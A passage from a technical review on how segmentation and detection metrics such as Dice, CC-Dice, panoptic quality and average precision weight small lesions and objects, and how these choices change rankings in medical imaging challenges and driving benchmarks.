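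*Redefining Instance Matching* (Großkopf, Kundu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this reasoning fails when objects are small and densely packed, or have ambiguous boundaries, as with multiple sclerosis lesions and brain metastases. PQ treats an IoU of exactly 0.5 the same as no overlap. *Maximum Matching Accuracy* (2026) also criticizes PQ as unstable around the threshold. If a scan has one lesion, a tiny change in the outline can reduce the scan's PQ from just over 0.5 to zero.

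PQ can also rise when a poor detection disappears. In the example with the tight outline, the small lesion's IoU of 0.28 is too low for a match, so it adds half a false positive and half a false negative to the denominator, and PQ is 2 / (2 + ½ + ½) = 0.667. If the model doesn't mark the small lesion at all, the false positive disappears and PQ rises to 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.80, while CC-Dice falls from 0.812 to 0.667. Jaus and colleagues shrank their predicted spheres step by step and saw PQ drop abruptly when a sphere fell below the matching threshold, then rise again when it vanished.

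Großkopf and colleagues propose averaging PQ over all thresholds from 0 to 1. This makes the score less dependent on any one threshold, but it can still reward a model for deleting a poor detection. In the same example, the average is 0.69 with the small lesion's tight outline and 0.80 without it. Even at thresholds where the small lesion counts as found, its low IoU lowers PQ to 0.76.

A matching threshold can hide a partly correct prediction. *Adaptive Post-Processing Drives Instance-Level Detection in Stroke Lesion Segmentation* (Liu, Ottesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient in the training data for ISLES'26, a 2026 challenge on stroke lesions. The patient had a thin lesion of 37.1 ml along one of the brain's fluid-filled cavities. The paper's model marked 10.0 ml, of which 8.9 ml was correct. The challenge requires an IoU of at least 0.25 for a match, and the best match had 0.209,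 so lesion F1 was zero. Ordinary Dice would have been 0.380, but the challenge applies the same rule to Dice, so the model scored zero on both measures, as a blank prediction would have.

Liu and colleagues adapted their system to this rule. They lowered the probability at which it marks a voxel from 0.5 to 0.35, to push partly marked lesions past the rule's threshold. They also removed small predicted fragments, with a stricter size limit for patients with a large total lesion volume. Together these steps raised lesion F1 by 0.032 in cross-validation, about six times as much as any architecture change they tried. Some of this improvement is real, since on one scan the steps removed 12 of 17 predicted regions and raised lesion F1 from 0.261 to 0.667. But the average error in lesion volume grew by 0.07 ml, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the lower probability threshold.

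### Models trained to find every lesion

If a score gives small lesions more weight, developers can also train a model on it. Bouteille, Jaus and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Look Closer*, turned the CC-Dice procedure into a training loss, the quantity that training minimizes. They kept nnU-Net's usual loss, which combines Dice with a voxel-by-voxel error called cross-entropy, and added the average of the same loss over the regions around each lesion. They tested it with five-fold cross-validation on five collections of brain scans. Each cell gives the result with the usual loss, then with the added term:

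| Data set | Lesion recall | Lesion precision | Lesion F1 | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lacunes (small cavities) | 0.321 → 0.370 | 0.375 → 0.429 | 0.333 → 0.366 | 0.277 → 0.266 |
| Microbleeds | 0.542 → 0.578 | 0.534 → 0.601 | 0.510 → 0.562 | 0.395 → 0.425 |
| Brain metastases | 0.799 → 0.812 | 0.845 → 0.843 | 0.801 → 0.800 | 0.675 → 0.675 |
| White matter lesions | 0.656 → 0.643 | 0.756 → 0.749 | 0.696 → 0.685 | 0.771 → 0.771 |
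| Gliomas (BraTS 2020) | 0.451 → 0.529 | 0.771 → 0.052 | 0.493 → 0.084 | 0.917 → 0.917 |

Recall rose on four of the five data sets, but precision on the gliomas fell to about 5%. Neither form of Dice reflected the many false alarms. Ordinary Dice stayed at 0.917, and CC-Dice even rose from 0.418 to 0.444.

Bouteille and colleagues think the labels are the likely cause. A glioma is often labeled as one large region with small annotation artifacts nearby. The new loss penalizes a model heavily for missing any of these artifacts, but very little for adding small false regions around the tumor. BraTS introduced its minimum volumes to keep such fragments out of the score, but this training loss had no minimum.

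They also conclude that the gains in recall were spread across lesion sizes. That isn't true of the metastasis data, where recall rose from 0.385 to 0.507 for the smallest quarter of lesions but only from 0.918 to 0.921 for the largest quarter.

The low precision was not limited to gliomas. In their 2026 follow-up, Bouteille and colleagues trained models on five data sets that also covered liver tumors, strokes and whole-body cancer scans. The per-lesion loss raised recall on all five but lowered precision on four, by as much as 0.363. On those four data sets, the model trained with this loss had the highest CC-Dice and the lowest lesion F1 of the four models compared. On whole-body scans without any tumors, it marked an average of 10.8 false regions per scan, compared with 5.5 for the model trained with the usual loss.

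Their remedy, BiCC, also divides the image into regions around the predicted lesions, so each false alarm gets its own penalty. With equal weight on the two divisions, BiCC had a higher lesion F1 than the usual loss on three data sets and about the same on the other two. In tests on two of the data sets, putting more weight on the predicted regions raised precision but lowered recall.

In *Component-Adaptive and Lesion-Level Supervision for Improved Small Structure Segmentation in Brain MRI*, Luu, Pavlovskiy and Tuchinov (2026) examined why models miss small lesions. They trained nnU-Net on MSLesSeg, the collection of multiple sclerosis scans that Basit and colleagues also used. With the usual loss, the model assigned a probability below 0.1 to every voxel in 82% of lesions up to 10 mm³, so lowering the threshold for marking a voxel would recover few of them. Four other architectures trained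 with the same loss did no better, which suggests that the loss contributed more to the problem than the network did.

A new loss, CATMIL, gives lesions of different sizes similar weight and adds a penalty for each lesion in which the model marks no voxel with confidence. On 12 test scans from six patients, recall for lesions up to 150 voxels rose from 0.796 to 0.873, and the average number of missed lesions per scan fell from 4.95 to 2.57. Dice hardly changed (0.780 and 0.783). But CATMIL produced 20.3 false alarms per scan, compared with 5.4 to 7.0 for the losses that weight voxels equally or by type of error, and lesion F1 fell from 0.843 to 0.757.

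Most of these false alarms were tiny, so Luu and colleagues removed every predicted region smaller than five voxels. Lesion F1 recovered to 0.842, and small-lesion recall remained at 0.855. Six patients are too few for firm conclusions, but cross-validation on another 47 patients confirmed the gain in recall, though F1 was still slightly lower.

On a second data set with finer voxels, CATMIL produced about 150 false alarms per scan, and removing regions under five voxels was no longer enough. A 20-voxel filter reduced the false alarms to the level seen with the usual loss, but Luu and colleagues chose that size after seeing the results. A minimum volume that works on one set of scans may not work on another.

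### Whether every lesion should count equally

Jaus and colleagues assume that a tumor's size is unrelated to its clinical relevance. That is a clinical judgment, and their experiments don't test it against patient outcomes. Saluja and colleagues make a similar judgment for BraTS, writing that detecting small lesions is as important in practice as detecting large ones. Yet their rules give a 40-voxel region full weight if it is a metastasis and none if it is part of a glioma.

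Luu and colleagues cite consensus guidelines under which a multiple sclerosis lesion should generally be at least 3 mm long to count toward a diagnosis, with exceptions for a few parts of the brain. Weighting every marked region equally would therefore overvalue many of the tiniest ones. But the guidelines don't support weighting by volume either, because a 4 mm lesion and a 20 mm lesion each count as one. CATMIL also raised recall for lesions of at least 3 mm, the ones doctors would count, from 0.870 to 0.944.

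The right weights also depend on how the doctor uses the scan. Finding small lesions matters most for early diagnosis, but Basit and colleagues point out that tracking the disease over time requires accurate outlines of lesions of every size. If software draws a lesion too large, the disease may seem to be getting worse when it isn't, and a score that only counts detections would miss that error.

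Researchers also disagree about how serious false alarms are. Luu and colleagues consider them less serious than misses when a radiologist reviews the results and can dismiss them. Basit and colleagues warn that even a few could lead to a wrong diagnosis at an early stage. Bouteille and colleagues note that each one may need its own inspection. A score meant to guide a clinical decision has to account for this extra work, but CC-Dice penalizes a false alarm according to the size of the nearest lesion, which has little to do with the radiologist's time.

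Even scores that weight lesions equally usually do so only within a scan. BraTS averages over the lesions in each scan, then compares teams scan by scan. Missing one lesion lowers a patient's score by 0.02 if the patient has 50 lesions and the model marks the rest exactly, but lowers it to zero if the patient has only that lesion. The single lesion therefore counts 50 times as much as one of the 50, even if the two are identical in size and position. This may be sensible, since missing a patient's only lesion could mean missing the disease altogether.

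## When the metric decides who wins a segmentation challenge

Researchers in medical imaging often compare programs in challenges, where the organizers score every team's program on the same test images. The winner becomes the standard that later programs have to beat. Dice and the per-lesion scores weight lesions differently, so the winner can depend on which score the organizers use. But rankings also change for reasons unrelated to lesion size, including chance, so a different ranking alone doesn't show that a metric has hidden small lesions.

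### From scores to ranks

Once each team has a score on each scan, organizers can rank the teams in two main ways. They can average each team's scores and rank the averages, or they can rank the teams on every scan and average the ranks. In this invented example, the two methods disagree:

| Team | Scan 1 | Scan 2 | Scan 3 | Scan 4 | Average score | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 1.50 |
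| B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 1.75 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 2.75 |

Team A comes last on average score and first on average rank. Its failure on scan 4 lowers its average score a lot but drops the team only two places in the ranking for that scan, and a score of 0.59 would have done the same. Ranking by median score also puts team A first, because the failure does not affect the median.

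Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It compares every pair of teams:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. In the example, team A's order relative to both B and C reverses, while B stays ahead of C, so tau is (1 − 2) / 3 = −0.33.

Tau is itself an aggregate metric, and it can hide the change that matters most, a new winner. Ten teams form 45 pairs, so if only the top two swap places, tau is still 0.96. If the last team moves to first and the others keep their order, tau is still 0.60.

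### The 2018 study of 150 challenges

*Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care* (Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2018) provides the best-known evidence that such choices matter. It covers 150 challenges held up to the end of 2016, with 549 tasks in total. The organizers used 97 different metrics, about half of them in only one task, and gave no reason for their choice in 77% of the tasks.

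Maier-Hein and colleagues then ranked the teams again in segmentation challenges from 2015. According to the study's preprint, *Is the winner really the best?* (Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2018), the organizers of 13 of the 14 segmentation challenges from 2015 supplied scores for each test case, covering 124 tasks. The researchers kept 56 tasks after dropping those with fewer than three algorithms or only one test case, and one whose organizers had argued against using the Hausdorff distance.

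In one of these tasks, the algorithm that ranked last of ten by Hausdorff distance ranked first by HD95. An algorithm with accurate outlines and a few stray voxels far away could get both rankings, because HD95 leaves out the largest errors.

The method of averaging also affected the rankings. Using the Hausdorff distance throughout, Maier-Hein and colleagues compared ranking by mean with ranking by median, and ranking by average score with ranking by average rank. In some tasks almost every team changed position. They found important changes even where tau was fairly high, at 0.74 in one example and 0.85 in another.

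Rankings were also unstable when the metric and the averaging method stayed the same. The researchers tested this by bootstrapping. They drew 1,000 random samples of each task's test cases with replacement, so a sample could repeat some cases and omit others, and ranked the teams again on each sample. The original winner was stable in only 21% of the tasks with Dice, 11% with the Hausdorff distance and 9% with HD95. One reason is that test sets were small, with a median of 20 cases across all tasks in the study. Maier-Hein and colleagues report in the preprint that in one task, 67% of the losing teams could each have come first if a particular test case had been removed.

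The ranking could also change depending on who drew the reference outlines. Four of the tasks had outlines from more than one person, which allowed 13 comparisons between annotators. Rankings based on Dice differed in 15% of these comparisons, those based on the Hausdorff distance in 46%, and those based on HD95 in 62%.

A team could even win by withholding its worst results. Many organizers left missing results out of the average, so a withheld failure didn't lower a team's score. Maier-Hein and colleagues removed every result with a Dice score below 0.5 from one algorithm at a time. Of the 419 algorithms that had not won, 25% would have come first. They chose 0.5 because a team could probably spot such poor results by eye, without seeing the reference outlines.

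The study recommends ranking teams by average score, using the mean rather than the median, because the winner then stays first more often under resampling. Stability is a reasonable aim, but it doesn't make a ranking relevant, because a metric that gives small lesions almost no weight can still put the same team first in every sample.

*Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2024) concludes that organizers who don't check how robust a ranking is may pick a winner by chance. In *Methods and open-source toolkit for analyzing and visualizing challenge results*, Wiesenfarth, Reinke and colleagues (2021) note that researchers had given almost no attention to uncertainty in challenge results, and they released software for examining it.

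Some organizers now make these checks. Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *FUGC*, used that toolkit in a challenge where programs had to outline the two lips of the cervix in 300 test ultrasound images. They compared five ranking schemes. On the Hausdorff distance for the anterior lip, team T1 came first by mean score and team T4 came first under the other four schemes. The two teams' average distances, 29.0 and 29.6, did not differ significantly. The task has no lesions, so missed small lesions can't explain the change in winner.

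### A reversal that lesion size could explain

Jaus and colleagues scored four models on AutoPET, a set of whole-body cancer scans with about ten metastases per patient, both in the standard way and separately for each tumor (the scores marked CC). For HD95, lower is better. Lesion size is a plausible cause of the flip in ranking between UNETR and DynUNet.

| Model | Dice | CC-Dice | Surface Dice | CC-Surface Dice | HD95 | CC-HD95 |
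|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnU-Net | 67.5 | 47.4 | 66.3 | 52.5 | 71.1 | 46.4 |
| SwinUNETR | 54.8 | 38.4 | 49.0 | 40.2 | 174 | 130 |
| UNETR | 41.6 | 28.0 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 211 | 157 |
| DynUNet | 33.5 | 30.5 | 28.5 | 32.8 | 190 | 114 |

UNETR leads DynUNet by 8.1 points on Dice but trails it by 2.5 on CC-Dice, which counts each tumor equally. Switching from Dice to CC-Dice lowers UNETR's score by 13.6 points and DynUNet's by only 3.0. nnU-Net's score drops even more, by 20.1 points, but its lead on Dice was large enough that it stays first.

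The same two models swap places on surface Dice. On HD95, DynUNet leads UNETR under both versions but swaps places with SwinUNETR. DynUNet therefore overtakes another model on all three kinds of score when the weighting changes, though not always the same one.

The order of the models doesn't change on HECKTOR, the head and neck scans with about two tumors per patient. DynUNet leads UNETR by 18 points, so a moderate effect of weighting could not have reversed them. But the weighting also barely changed any model's Dice, so even two models half a point apart would have kept their order. That is a better reason to treat HECKTOR as a control.

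HECKTOR also differs from AutoPET in the type of cancer and the part of the body, and Jaus and colleagues trained separate models on it. They expected in advance that the number of tumors would explain the results, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

Four models form only six pairs, and one of the six flips on Dice. That proves such a flip can happen on real scans, but gives very little evidence of how often. The flip also affects only third and fourth place. The published table has no error bars, so DynUNet's 2.5-point lead on CC-Dice might disappear with other patients or after retraining.

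UNETR may have done worse relative to the other models because it missed small tumors, or because it marked more false regions near them, where CC-Dice penalizes false regions most. Measuring each model's recall by tumor size and counting its false alarms would help separate these explanations.

### Averaging by patient or by voxel

A similar reversal can happen without any per-lesion score. Elbatel, Ghonim and colleagues (2026), in *TriALS*, report on a challenge to find liver lesions in CT scans taken without contrast dye. They computed Dice for each scan and averaged the results, and they also computed a single pooled Dice over the voxels of all scans. Two of the leading teams, MIC and WLAI, got these scores for the lesions that annotators had marked on the scans without dye:

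| Test set | Scans | MIC, average per scan | WLAI, average per scan | MIC, pooled | WLAI, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 17 | 0.621 | 0.488 | 0.599 | 0.760 |
| Egypt | 28 | 0.552 | 0.230 | 0.413 | 0.272 |
| External hospital | 25 | 0.674 | 0.516 | 0.840 | 0.793 |

On the Chinese scans, MIC leads by 0.133 when each scan counts equally but trails by 0.161 when each voxel counts equally. Lesion sizes vary widely in that set. On images with contrast, 13% of the lesions are under 100 mm³ and 29% are over 100,000 mm³. MIC leads on both scores in the Egyptian scans, where most lesions are small, with 64% under 1,000 mm³.

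The external scans also have very uneven lesion sizes, with 27% under 100 mm³ and 20% over 100,000 mm³, yet MIC stays ahead. Uneven sizes make a reversal possible, but it happens only if the two programs have different strengths.

The organizers ranked teams on each of up to 11 metrics and averaged the ranks, so neither version of Dice decided the challenge alone. MIC came first overall. Averaging many metrics can still give one kind of error more weight than anyone intended. Four of the 11 metrics assigned a penalty of 9,001 to every missed lesion and false alarm, far more than any real boundary error. Elbatel and colleagues acknowledge that these four metrics converged to almost the same values and mainly reflected how completely a program had detected the lesions.

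In effect, the ranking counted detection at least four times. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* advises organizers to choose metrics that measure different properties. It cites an analysis of 138 challenges, in three of which the organizers had unknowingly used two versions of the same metric in their rankings.

### Thousands of ways to compare four models

Comparing two metrics doesn't show how many other reasonable choices would also change the order. In *MIRTO*, Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee (2026) tried 15,552 evaluation settings on four models that learn what healthy brains look like and mark whatever seems abnormal. The test data were scans of 312 patients with brain tumors. The settings combined six metrics, three ways of averaging, and four limits on the volume of false positives with other choices, such as how to set the alarm threshold and what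 counts as finding a lesion. Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee consider every setting defensible.

For each pair of models, they calculated a flip share, the share of settings in which the pair takes its less common order:

flip share = (settings with the less common order + half of the ties) / all settings

It runs from 0, when one model always leads, to 0.5, when each leads equally often. A value near 0.5 can mean either that the order really depends on the evaluation or that the models are too close to separate. Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee therefore also report how large the leads are and how many are statistically significant in each direction. The last two columns below are for Dice only, and the significance tests cover 12 combinations of false-positive limit and averaging method.

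| Pair | Flip share, all metrics | Median difference in Dice | Significant leads out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REFLECT and UCCD | 0.47 | 0.043 | UCCD 7, REFLECT 1 |
| REFLECT and cDDPM | 0.47 | 0.055 | cDDPM 5, REFLECT 4 |
| UCCD and cDDPM | 0.39 | 0.029 | UCCD 10 |

The fourth model, AnomalyDINO, was so much weaker that its flip share with each of the others was at most 0.011.

REFLECT and cDDPM are the clearest case of a real reversal, since each has several significant leads. UCCD and cDDPM are closer to a tie, even though UCCD has ten significant leads. The researchers set the thresholds using 24 other patients, and on the test scans UCCD's threshold produced more false positives than cDDPM's. With a limit of 20 cm³, UCCD led by 0.020. When the researchers adjusted both thresholds to equalize the average false-positive volume, the difference was −0.001, so UCCD's lead came from its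 threshold rather than from a better map of the tumor.

Each setting counts equally toward a flip share, so the share depends on which settings the researchers include. The four models ranked in the same order in every setting on voxel AUROC, which measures how reliably a model scores tumor voxels higher than healthy ones. Adding more metrics of that kind would lower the flip shares without changing any model. Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee also developed their method on the same 312 patients, so they describe all their tests as exploratory.

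Their study also shows that pooled Dice is a weighted average of the patients' Dice scores. Each patient's weight is their predicted volume plus their true tumor volume, divided by the total of both volumes over all patients. Pooling therefore helps a model that does best on patients with large tumors or large predictions. With a limit of 20 cm³, REFLECT scored 0.497 on the per-patient average and 0.568 on pooled Dice, while UCCD scored 0.539 and 0.548, so pooling moved REFLECT ahead of UCCD.

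This flip is less certain than it looks, because UCCD's lead of 0.042 per patient is significant but REFLECT's pooled lead of 0.020 is not. With a false-positive limit of 40 cm³, REFLECT's pooled lead grows to 0.056 and is significant, but the averages per patient are almost tied, at 0.554 and 0.551. UCCD's and REFLECT's significant leads therefore come from different false-positive limits as well as different averages.

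The flip also does not reflect skill at finding small lesions, meaning those up to about 17 cm³, the volume of a ball 32 mm across. REFLECT, UCCD and cDDPM each found at most 12 of the 165 small lesions and more than 90% of the large ones, and they missed largely the same lesions.

### When to attribute a flip to size

The weighting rule gives a way to check whether size caused a flip. Suppose system A leads by a points on large lesions, system B leads by b points on small ones, and the large lesions have a total weight of w. A leads overall when:

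w > b / (a + b)

If A is 10 points better on large lesions and B is 5 points better on small ones, A leads whenever the large lesions have more than a third of the weight. Suppose large lesions make up 10% of the lesions and 90% of the volume. Weighting by volume puts A ahead by 8.5 points, while weighting each lesion equally puts B ahead by 3.5. If A were better in both size groups, no weighting of the two groups could put B ahead, and a change in ranking would need another explanation.

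An evaluator can therefore attribute a flip to size if three conditions hold:

- Each system's lead is larger than sampling noise under the metric that favors it.
- One system is better on large lesions and the other on small ones, and the change in weights between these groups is enough to reverse the order.
- The order stays the same where lesions are similar in size, or where changing their weights has no effect.

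| Flip | Larger than noise | Follows size groups | Absent where weights don't matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last to first between Hausdorff distance and HD95 | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| UNETR and DynUNet on AutoPET | No error bars | No results by size | Yes, on HECKTOR |
| MIC and WLAI on Chinese liver scans | Uncertain, with 17 scans | Not reported for each team | No suitable test set |
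| REFLECT and UCCD at 20 cm³ | Only UCCD's lead | By patient, not by lesion | Not tested |
| T1 and T4 on cervix images | No | No lesions | Not applicable |

The largest of these flips, from last place to first, has the least evidence that structure size caused it. A missed small lesion could produce this pattern, but so could a stray false region, and the published results don't break down errors by structure size. Chance is another possible explanation, because the winner on HD95 was stable in only 9% of tasks.

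The Egyptian liver scans are not an ideal control for the Chinese ones because their lesions vary widely in volume. Three of the 222 lesions are over 100,000 mm³, and each of these is larger than about 180 median-sized lesions combined. Elbatel and colleagues report that all teams did poorly on the smallest lesions, but that doesn't show whether MIC found more of them than WLAI did.

None of the five flips meets all three conditions. The AutoPET case would be the easiest to settle because it needs only a more detailed analysis of the existing predictions. Resampling the patients would show whether both leads are larger than noise. If size caused the flip, DynUNet should do better on small tumors and UNETR on large ones, and Dice and CC-Dice should rank the two models the same way in patients whose tumors are all about the same size.

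## How object detection scores decide which objects matter

Object detection scores count objects, whereas Dice counts voxels and so favors large lesions. A detector draws a box around each car or pedestrian it finds, and the standard score, average precision (AP), counts a nearby car and a tiny distant one once each. AP therefore gives objects equal weight, as per-lesion scores do for lesions in medical imaging. Equal weighting can be a mistake for a self-driving car, because missing a car on a collision course matters far more than missing one that is driving away.

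### From boxes to average precision

A detector gives every box a confidence score. The evaluator goes through the boxes from most to least confident and checks whether each one matches a real object that no earlier box has matched. Depending on the benchmark, a match requires either a minimum IoU, often 0.5 or 0.7, or a maximum distance between the centers of the two boxes. Unmatched boxes count as false alarms, and unmatched objects count as misses.

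Suppose there are four cars and the detector draws five boxes. After each box, the evaluator computes precision and recall for all the boxes so far:

| Box, by confidence | Matches a car | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | No | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | No | 0.60 | 0.75 |

These pairs form the precision-recall curve, and AP is the area under it. The evaluator multiplies each rise in recall by the precision at that point and adds up the results:

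AP = 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.69

The detector missed the fourth car, so that car adds nothing to the score, and the score would be the same if the detector had missed any of the other three instead. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over all object classes, such as cars, trucks and pedestrians.

### What a single mean conceals

In COCO, a widely used collection of everyday photographs, objects of up to 1,024 pixels (32 × 32) count as small, and researchers often report separate scores for small, medium and large objects. *Towards Large-Scale Small Object Detection* (Cheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) reports that DyHead, a leading detector at the time, scored 57.5% on large objects, 50.3% on medium ones and 28.3% on small ones.

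As with small lesions, part of this gap may come from the matching rule. A box that is 6 pixels too far right and 6 pixels too far down has an IoU of 0.718 for a 70 × 70 pixel object but only 0.325 for a 20 × 20 pixel one, which is below the usual thresholds for a match.

The driving benchmark nuScenes matches boxes by the distance between their centers instead. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) reports that the benchmark's creators argued this treats objects of different sizes more evenly. But a fixed distance is more lenient for small objects relative to their size. The loosest of the four nuScenes settings accepts a box centered almost 4 m from a pedestrian's center.

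Scores also differ between rare and frequent classes. *Evaluating Large-Vocabulary Object Detectors* (Dave, Dollár and colleagues, 2021) tested a standard detector on LVIS, a collection of photographs with 1,203 classes of object. The detector's mAP was 22.6% overall, 28.6% on frequent classes and 12.6% on rare ones. The average rare class has 3.6 labeled objects in the test data, compared with 569 for the average frequent class. Since mAP weights classes equally, an object in the average rare class counts about 160 times as much as one in the average frequent class.

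Dave and colleagues also computed a pooled AP, which puts the boxes of all classes on a single curve so that every object counts equally. Rare classes have almost no influence on it, because they contain only about 0.5% of the labeled objects. When the researchers adjusted one detector's confidence scores to make them more comparable between classes, pooled AP rose from 27.8% to 29.5%, while the score on rare classes fell from 16.1% to 13.1%.

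### A cap that rewards a worse ordering

In principle, mAP scores each class independently, but benchmarks limit the number of boxes per image to keep the evaluation manageable, and all classes share that limit. Dave and colleagues use a toy example to show how this can distort the score.

The detector can output at most two boxes per image and has three candidates. Two are for class A, each with a confidence of 1.0, and one is for class B, with a confidence of 0.8. The confidence scores are perfectly accurate, so the A boxes are certain to be correct and the B box has an 80% chance of being correct.

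| Boxes kept | AP for class A | Expected AP for class B | Mean | Expected correct boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both A boxes | 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| One A box and the B box | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 1.8 |

Replacing a confident detection with a less confident one raises the score from 0.50 to 0.65. Without the limit, the order of the classes wouldn't matter.

The same trick works on LVIS, which allows 300 boxes per image. Dave and colleagues kept only the 10,000 most confident boxes for each class across the whole data set, which removed many boxes for frequent classes and made room for rare ones. The mAP rose from 22.6% to 23.8%, and the score on rare classes from 12.6% to 15.5%, although the detector had not changed. When they raised the limit to 10,000 boxes per image, the score on rare classes reached 19.8%, so the usual limit had been excluding many correct detections of rare objects.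 On COCO, which has only 80 classes, raising the limit made almost no difference.

The limit can also change which of two ways to train a detector scores higher. One picks a class first and then an image that contains it, so that rare classes appear more often, and the other picks images at random. Picking a class first scored higher with the usual limit, 19.2% to 18.4%, but lower with a separate limit for each class, 21.5% to 22.8%.

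### Equal weight or weight by harm

Evaluators can correct a bias toward large things in two ways. Size-neutral weighting gives every lesion or object the same weight. Harm-based weighting gives more weight to failures that would do more damage. Both require a way to tell objects apart, but harm-based weighting also requires a rule for estimating how much damage each failure would do.

Weighting every object equally may be a reasonable stand-in for harm with metastases, but on the road, an object's size in the image depends on its distance, which is related to danger. A near car may require immediate braking while a distant one may be irrelevant, so counting them equally gives the distant car too much weight. Counting pixels would favor the near car, but it would also favor a truck over a pedestrian at the same distance, even though the pedestrian is far more vulnerable.

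### The 2022 criticality study

Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022) made an early attempt at harm-based weighting in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*. They compared nine detectors on 150 driving sequences from nuScenes, each 20 seconds long. Two of the detectors used cameras and seven used lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. They included only cars within 50 m.

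Each car gets three weights between 0 and 1, all with the same formula:

weight = 1 − (x / limit)², or 0 if x is above the limit

For the distance weight, x is how far away the car is now. For the collision-course weight, x is how close it would come if both vehicles kept their current speed and direction. For the time weight, x is the time until that closest point. The last two weights are zero if the car is moving away. The three combine into one criticality weight:

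criticality = 1 − (1 − distance weight) × (1 − collision-course weight) × (1 − time weight)

A single high weight is therefore enough to make a car critical. Ceccarelli and Montecchi then replaced the counts in precision and recall with sums of these weights, so missing a critical car lowers recall more than missing an irrelevant one. A false alarm lowers precision more if the imaginary car seems about to hit the vehicle, since the vehicle might brake needlessly. Critical AP is the area under the resulting precision-recall curve.

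The result depends on the three limits. Ceccarelli and Montecchi tried ten limits for distance, ten for the closest approach and 15 for time, which gave 1,500 combinations. The ranking of the nine detectors differed from the ordinary AP ranking in 567 combinations (38%) when a match required the centers to be within 0.5 m, and in 1,425 (95%) when the matching distance was 4 m.

The detector with the highest AP, REG1.6, lost first place in some settings. These examples are among the settings with the largest changes in ranking:

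| Detector | AP, 0.5 m | Critical AP, 0.5 m | AP, 4 m | Critical AP, 4 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REG1.6 | 0.722 | 0.7895 | 0.889 | 0.9264 |
| SSNREG | 0.717 | 0.7903 | 0.886 | 0.9293 |
| REG400 | 0.690 | 0.7616 | 0.884 | 0.9267 |

SSNREG's lead is only 0.0008 at 0.5 m and 0.0026 at 4 m, and the study has no error bars. The lidar detectors also have similar ordinary AP scores, especially at 4 m, where four of the six gaps between adjacent detectors in the ranking are 0.003 or less, so small changes in weight could easily reorder them. The 1,500 settings overlap heavily, so they aren't independent tests. The study shows that the choice between similar detectors depends on the weights, but it doesn't show that ordinary AP favors a dangerous detector.

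The weights can be wrong. The table applies the formula to four invented cars, with limits of 20 m for distance, 20 m for the closest approach and 8 seconds for time.

| Car | Distance weight | Collision-course weight | Time weight | Criticality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m away, will come within 2 m in 2 s | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Oncoming in the next lane, 40 m away, will pass 4 m to the side in 3 s | 0 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
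| Crossing 40 m away, will come no closer than 39 m, in 1 s | 0 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 25 m ahead, at exactly the same speed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The oncoming car will pass safely and the crossing car will never come near, but both count almost as much as the car that may be about to collide. The car ahead does not count at all, although it would become dangerous as soon as it braked.

### Whether danger weights predict crashes

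Two years later, Ceccarelli and Montecchi acknowledged in *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) that there was little evidence that such weights make driving safer. They tested two detectors on ten nuScenes sequences with a measure from *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020). It compares the route that planning software chooses based on the detected objects with the route it would choose based on the real ones, and zero means no difference. When this measure disagreed with standard metrics, people agreed with it 79% of the time.

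The detector REG had a higher average precision than FCOS3D (0.45 and 0.32), but the routes planned from its detections were much worse, with a median difference of 22.7 compared with 0.99. Ceccarelli and Montecchi then kept every box that seemed highly critical, even if the detector had little confidence in it. REG's median difference rose to 27.3, which they attribute to the many boxes kept around objects that didn't exist. In one scene, though, the rule restored a bus that the detector had discarded, and the planned route improved. They note that the difference in routes doesn't measure safety directly, because even a small change in route can be dangerous.

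Schreier and colleagues ran a more direct test in simulated driving. They put 16 detectors (eight designs, each at two stages of training) into the same driving software and ran it on 36 routes. The absolute correlation between AP and the number of collisions was 0.903. Giving nearby objects more weight raised it to 0.955, but lowered the correlation with the overall driving score, which also depends on how much of the route the car completes. They explain that weighting by closeness rewards defensive driving, and defensive cars don't get as far.

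The improvement from 0.903 to 0.955 could be due to chance, because with 16 detectors, a correlation of 0.903 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.74 to 0.97. Two other measures in the experiment, based on how much detection errors changed the planned route, predicted collisions worse than ordinary AP did, with correlations of 0.770 and 0.653. A measure that seems closer to the driving task therefore doesn't necessarily predict collisions better.

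In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) model harm differently. Their score is based on whether the predicted box covers the whole object as seen from the car, and whether it places the object too far away. Placing a truck too far away is more dangerous than placing it too near, but the two errors can have the same IoU. In their earlier simulations, combining this score with the standard nuScenes score gave a correlation of 0.925 with the collision rate, compared with 0.699 for mAP.

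### Safety scores that include severity

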